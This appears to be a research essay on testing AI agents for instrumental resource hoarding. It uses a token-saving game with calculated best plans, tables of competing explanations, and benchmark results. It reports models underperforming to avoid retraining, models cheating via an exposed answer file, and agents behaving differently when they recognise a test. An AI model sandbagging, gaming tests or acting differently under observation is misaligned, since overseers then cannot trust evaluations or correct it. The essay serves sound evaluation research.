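Suppose a tester gives each of three agents a stock that grows by 5% a step and a reward proportional to what it spends. One agent is impatient, with γ = 0.90. The other two have γ = 0.99, but one believes that 5% of the stock will spoil at each step, and the other believes there is a 5% chance at each step that someone will cancel the task. To the impatient agent, a unit kept for one step is worth 0.945 times as much as a unit spent now. To the other two, it is worth about 0.988 times as much, so all three spend everything immediately.

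The tester can separate them by changing one condition at a time:

1. Raising the return shows how much growth each agent needs before it will wait. The impatient agent starts to save when the return is above 11.1%, and the other two when it is above 6.3%.
2. Guaranteeing that nobody will cancel the task removes one agent's reason for spending early. If it believes the guarantee, it now saves at any return above about 1%, while the others behave as before.
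3. Guaranteeing that nothing will spoil does the same for the agent that was worried about spoilage.

Tannira and Bettencourt recommend that experimenters studying people and animals vary the growth, volatility and perishability of rewards separately from the hazards, so that they don't attribute everything to a single discount rate.

Tests of instrumental convergence have the same problem. A test with one horizon and one return neither confirms nor refutes the thesis. An agent may spend early even if the thesis is true, because resources can be useful for almost any goal even when waiting for more isn't worthwhile. Saving isn't enough to show that the thesis is true, since the agent may value the stock for itself or be following a habit. The thesis more specifically predicts how saving should change with the return, the deadline and the agent's goal.

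### A game with a known best plan

A better test starts with a task whose best policy the tester can calculate. Suppose an agent has 100 tokens and ten rounds to spend them. In each round it scores the square root of the number of tokens it spends, so spending 25 tokens scores 5 points and spending 100 scores 10. Unspent tokens grow by 20% before the next round. Points from every round count equally, and tokens left after the tenth round are worth nothing.

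The tester can find the best plan in the same way as in the earlier savings model. If the agent spends x tokens in a round, one more token adds about 1/(2√x) points. Let A again be the growth factor, and w the weight of a point scored one round later, which is γ multiplied by the chance that the game continues. Moving a token to the next round should bring no gain, so

1/(2√x) = wA × 1/(2√x′), and therefore x′ = (wA)² × x

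A token kept for j rounds becomes Aʲ tokens. To pay for its spending j rounds later, the agent therefore has to set aside (w²A)ʲ times what it spends now. With n rounds left, the share of its tokens to spend now is

1 / (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹), where q = w²A

In the basic game, w = 1 and q = 1.2, so the agent should spend 3.9% of its tokens in the first round. The table shows how the best plan changes when the tester alters one condition.

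| Version of the game | Share to spend in round 1 | Largest stock under the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game: 20% growth, ten rounds | 3.9% | 184 tokens, in round 7 |
| No growth | 10% | 100 tokens, in round 1 |
| Five rounds | 13.4% | 104 tokens, in round 2 |
| Twenty rounds | 0.5% | 983 tokens, in round 17 |
| 10% chance of cancellation after each round | 11.3% | 117 tokens, in round 5 |

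An agent that builds up 184 tokens is following the best plan in the basic game but hoarding in every other version except the twenty-round one.

The formula works for any stock the agent has, so the tester can judge each decision separately. Otherwise, one early error would make all the agent's later decisions look wrong. For instance, an agent with five rounds left in the basic game should spend 13.4% of its tokens, even if earlier mistakes left it with too many.

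### Changing one condition at a time

The tester should vary the growth factor, the deadline and the risk of cancellation independently. For a language model, the prompt can state all three, along with how much points earned later count. A reinforcement-learning agent needs training with each value of the discount factor γ, and must be able to observe how many rounds remain. The tester should also train several agents in each condition, because the same algorithm can learn different saving policies by chance.

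A discount factor of 0.9 produces the same best plan as the 10% chance of cancellation, so a language model that only calculates the best plan should save the same amount in both cases. If it saves much less when the prompt mentions cancellation than when the prompt says that later points count 10% less, it may be responding more strongly to the risk of cancellation, or it may have misinterpreted one of the instructions.

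The test must include versions where the agent should save and versions where it should spend. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents use limited budgets, shows how an overall score can mislead when one kind dominates. Two simple policies that always spent budget on more help passed 76.3% and 73.0% of all tasks, but only 12.2% and 0% of the tasks designed to reward saving. The benchmark therefore also reports each agent's score on its worse group of tasks. The best language-model agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, passed 54% of the group that mostly tests spending and 96% of the group that tests saving, so it was more likely to fail by being too frugal.

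To test for precautionary saving, the tester can remove the other reasons to save, as Kaplowitz did for simulated households. In the token game, the tester could set growth to zero and add a small chance of a bill that ends the game if the agent can't pay. The tester can then calculate the right reserve by working backwards from the last round, and count anything above it as excess.

The test also has to vary the agents' final goals. *Instrumental Choices* acknowledges that its results don't establish convergence across final goals. In the token game, some agents could use tokens to translate books, some to design bridges and some to search for new materials, all with the same square-root formula. The best plan would be the same for every agent, and the thesis predicts that they would build up similar stocks.

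Agents with other goals should save less, such as an agent that needs only 40 tokens' worth of work or one that wants to finish as early as possible. Alparslan and colleagues cite the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that agents with different goals may naturally pursue different means. If most agents accumulated tokens even when their goals didn't call for it, that would be evidence of hoarding but not of instrumental reasoning.

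The tester should report results for each goal separately, because the percentage of goals that lead to saving depends on which goals the tester chose, just as the theorems' results depend on how a modeller counts states. The thesis would lose support if capable agents that knew the return and had a long deadline still failed to accumulate tokens for most of the goals that tokens would help achieve.

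**A resource with no use.** The game can offer grey tokens that the agent can't spend or exchange. Collecting one slightly lowers the agent's score, so the best number to collect is zero. An agent that collects them anyway may value holding tokens in general, as an agent given a bonus for holding tokens might. The rules must state clearly that grey tokens are useless, because otherwise an agent could reasonably keep some in case they had a use.

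The agent should know when the run ends, so the prompt should state the number of rounds, keep restating how many are left, and say that leftover tokens are worth nothing to the agent, the user or anyone else. The tester can then compare how the agent spends down its tokens near the end with the calculated drawdown, and move the deadline to see whether the agent's drawdown moves with it.

The prompt should say that the game ends after ten rounds, without describing the agent as dying or fighting to stay alive. In one of the earlier survival simulations, telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a game greatly reduced its attacks. In *Instrumental Choices*, however, a variant with what the paper calls existential framing produced 3 shortcuts in 210 runs, compared with 4 without it. The effect of survival language is therefore hard to predict, so the tester should also run a version that includes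 it.

Unclear instructions can cause similar problems. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh describe one case in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. DeepSeek R1 appeared to underperform on a test to avoid retraining, scoring 50% or less in about 60% of runs. When Kroiz and Singh rewrote the instructions so that the model couldn't conclude that the user wanted a low score, the rate fell to about 4%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6% to zero. Similarly, a model told to "manage the tokens carefully" may leave some unspent because it thinks the user wants it to.

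### What four explanations predict

An agent might save because it is pursuing its goal well, because it is attached to the tokens, because it is copying human habits, or because it has made a mistake. How its behaviour will change depends on which explanation is right.

| Change to the game | Instrumental accumulation | Attachment to the resource | Imitation of human habits | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
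| Tokens stop growing | Saves less, by the calculated amount | Saves less, but still too much | Keeps following the same rule of thumb | Changes its saving by the wrong amount, or not at all |
| The deadline moves closer | Draws down sooner | Draws down late or only in part | May ignore the deadline if the rule has none | May lose count of the rounds |
| Last round | Spends everything | Spends everything if the attachment is weak, keeps some if it is strong | Leaves a customary reserve | Has tokens left over or runs out early |
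| Useless tokens become available | Takes none | Collects them | Takes them if the story makes them seem valuable | Takes some until it understands the rules |
| New final goal with the same numbers | No change | Saves too much for every goal | Changes if the goal suggests different habits | No consistent pattern |
| New story with the same numbers | No change | No change if the resource is the same | Follows the habits that fit the new story | May change if one story is easier to understand |
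| The agent receives the calculated plan | No change | May still save more than the plan | Follows the plan if the habit was only a shortcut | Follows the plan and improves its score |

Imitation may explain some of the financial advice that Choukhmane and colleagues studied. A tester could check for this by running versions of the test that describe the tokens as a pension, a laboratory's computing budget and counters in a puzzle. If the agent leaves a reserve only in the pension version, it is probably imitating a human custom.

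However, changing the story may change more than the tone. A pension suggests heirs and medical bills, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. *Why did my model do that?*, a companion to Kroiz and Singh's article, warns that researchers may not know what a change to a prompt has altered. It recommends using several methods and checking whether their results agree.

Agents also often misallocate resources by mistake. *OutfitterBench* (2026) tests how agents allocate resources over a simulated season. A fixed rule made about 1,120 yuan on average and beat the Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Opus models in both simulated worlds. Only one model, Sol, beat the rule in both, averaging about 2,557 yuan. Han and colleagues conclude from their lending-company simulation that models struggle more with allocating resources over time than with analysing a single decision. A test of hoarding should therefore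 include a simple rule and some human players for comparison, to show how much of an agent's excess stock might come from the difficulty of the task.

### A numerical comparison

Four simulated agents show why one measurement isn't enough. The first follows the best plan. The second is attached to its tokens, so when it plans, it adds a private bonus of 0.05 points to its score for each token it still holds at the end of a round. The third follows a rule of thumb and always spends a tenth of what it has. The last overlooks growth and divides its tokens equally among the remaining rounds. The table shows how each would score in the ten-round game, excluding the private bonus.

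| Agent | Tokens after five rounds, 20% growth | Unspent at the end | Score | Tokens after five rounds, no growth | Unspent at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 177 | 0 | 50.9 | 50 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Attached to tokens | 245 | 363 | 23.8 | 92 | 0 | 25.1 |
| Spends a tenth each round | 147 | 180 | 37.8 | 59 | 35 | 25.2 |
| Overlooks growth | 124 | 0 | 49.3 | 50 | 0 | 31.6 |

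If tokens grow, the attached agent ends the game with 363 unused tokens. If they don't, it spends everything by the last round, but halfway through it holds 92 tokens, compared with 50 under the best plan. A test that measured only the final balance would miss this excess.

The rule-of-thumb agent shows the opposite pattern in the game with growth. Halfway through, it has fewer tokens than the best plan calls for, so it seems to be spending too freely. It then fails to speed up its spending near the end and wastes 180 tokens by leaving them unspent. Anyone who saw only that final balance might conclude that this agent was also attached to its tokens.

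The grey tokens would help distinguish these two agents. If the bonus also applied to grey tokens, holding one for all ten rounds would be worth 0.5 points to the attached agent, so it would give up nearly that much of its score to get one. The other agent, which has a bad rule for spending, would have no reason to collect a useless token.

The agent that overlooks growth holds 30% fewer tokens than it should halfway through the basic game, but loses only 3% of its score. In the game without growth, its behaviour is exactly right. The tester would have to vary the return to discover the mistake, and measure the stock as well as the score to see how large it is.

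Real agents may combine several of these tendencies. A language model could follow a human rule of thumb because it can't calculate the best plan, and could also have learned some attachment to resources during training. Giving it the plan would remove much of the first problem but leave the second, so the tester should estimate how much each change affects the agent's stock rather than expect every agent to fit one column of the table.

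### Do small games reveal anything about capable agents?

One objection is that results from a game with 100 tokens are weak evidence about a system that could acquire money, computers or political influence. Thorstad raised a similar doubt about the key-collecting agent. *Instrumental Choices* uses more realistic tasks than a token game, but calls them simplified proxies because they have no real users, lasting institutions or irreversible consequences.

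The objection is right about the scale of the behaviour. An agent in the token game can choose only how many tokens to spend, so the game can't show whether the agent would deceive someone to get more or stop others from taking them. A good result would therefore be weak evidence about whether agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity, and it would not establish that an agent is safe with greater opportunities.

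But testers can still use small games to distinguish between explanations of excess saving, and they can run these games on the most capable models available. Saving too much because of error should become less common as models improve or get more time to reason, but saving too much because of attachment may not. Testers could find out which is happening by comparing several generations of models under the same rules and wording.

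A more capable model can also accumulate more without hoarding. In the twenty-round game, the best plan turns 100 tokens into 983 before the final drawdown. A weak model might spend too early and never have more than 150, while a strong one would follow the best plan. A test for hoarding would not flag the strong model, even though it would accumulate more than six times as much. Someone worried about AI systems gathering resources should therefore look at the size of the stock as well as the excess over the best plan.

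A larger simulation can include the same choices. For example, an agent could manage a research team's computing budget for several months, with unused hours carried over and a known closing date. The tester would no longer have an exact formula for the best policy, but could estimate it by running many plans through the simulation. If an agent leaves tokens unspent in the game and computing hours unspent in the simulation, the result is less likely to depend on the details of either test.

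### What if the agent recognises the test?

Another objection is that an agent may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. *Instrumental Choices* searched the models' written responses and readable reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, or 0.65%. The true number could be higher, because some of the reasoning was encrypted and a model may suspect a test without saying so. Telling agents that they were being watched made little difference. They took the shortcut in 6 of 210 runs when told, compared with 4 when they weren't.

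Looking virtuous helps an agent less in the token game than in a test of whether it will break a rule. An agent that wanted to seem unattached to resources might spend half its tokens in every round, but in the basic game it would score 28.9 points, compared with 50.9 for the best plan. The right amount of saving differs between versions of the game, so an agent that is always thrifty or always spends freely won't do well across them.

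An agent that recognised the test could work out and follow the best plan, then behave differently in ordinary work. The game would measure its ability to save correctly but not its usual behaviour. Testers could check for this by telling some agents they are in a test and others they are doing a real job. If the agents told they are doing a job hold much larger stocks, the test results are a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

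A better test would measure saving where the agent has no reason to think about it. The tester could give a model a large program with a long list of bugs, a deadline and a fixed allowance of computing time, then record how much of the allowance remained each day while the model concentrated on the program. Kroiz and Singh recommend realistic settings for the same reason. In one of their games, some models cheated by reading an exposed file that contained the answer, but the models may have thought the file was part of the puzzle.

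Realism makes the best policy less certain, though. A developer might sensibly keep some computing time in case a new fault appears, and the tester would have to estimate how likely that was. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* that even worrying behaviour often has a harmless explanation. The token game's rules exclude most of those explanations, but they also make the game look like a test. Researchers therefore need both kinds of experiment, and should vary the return and the deadline in each to see whether the agent's stock changes in the same way.
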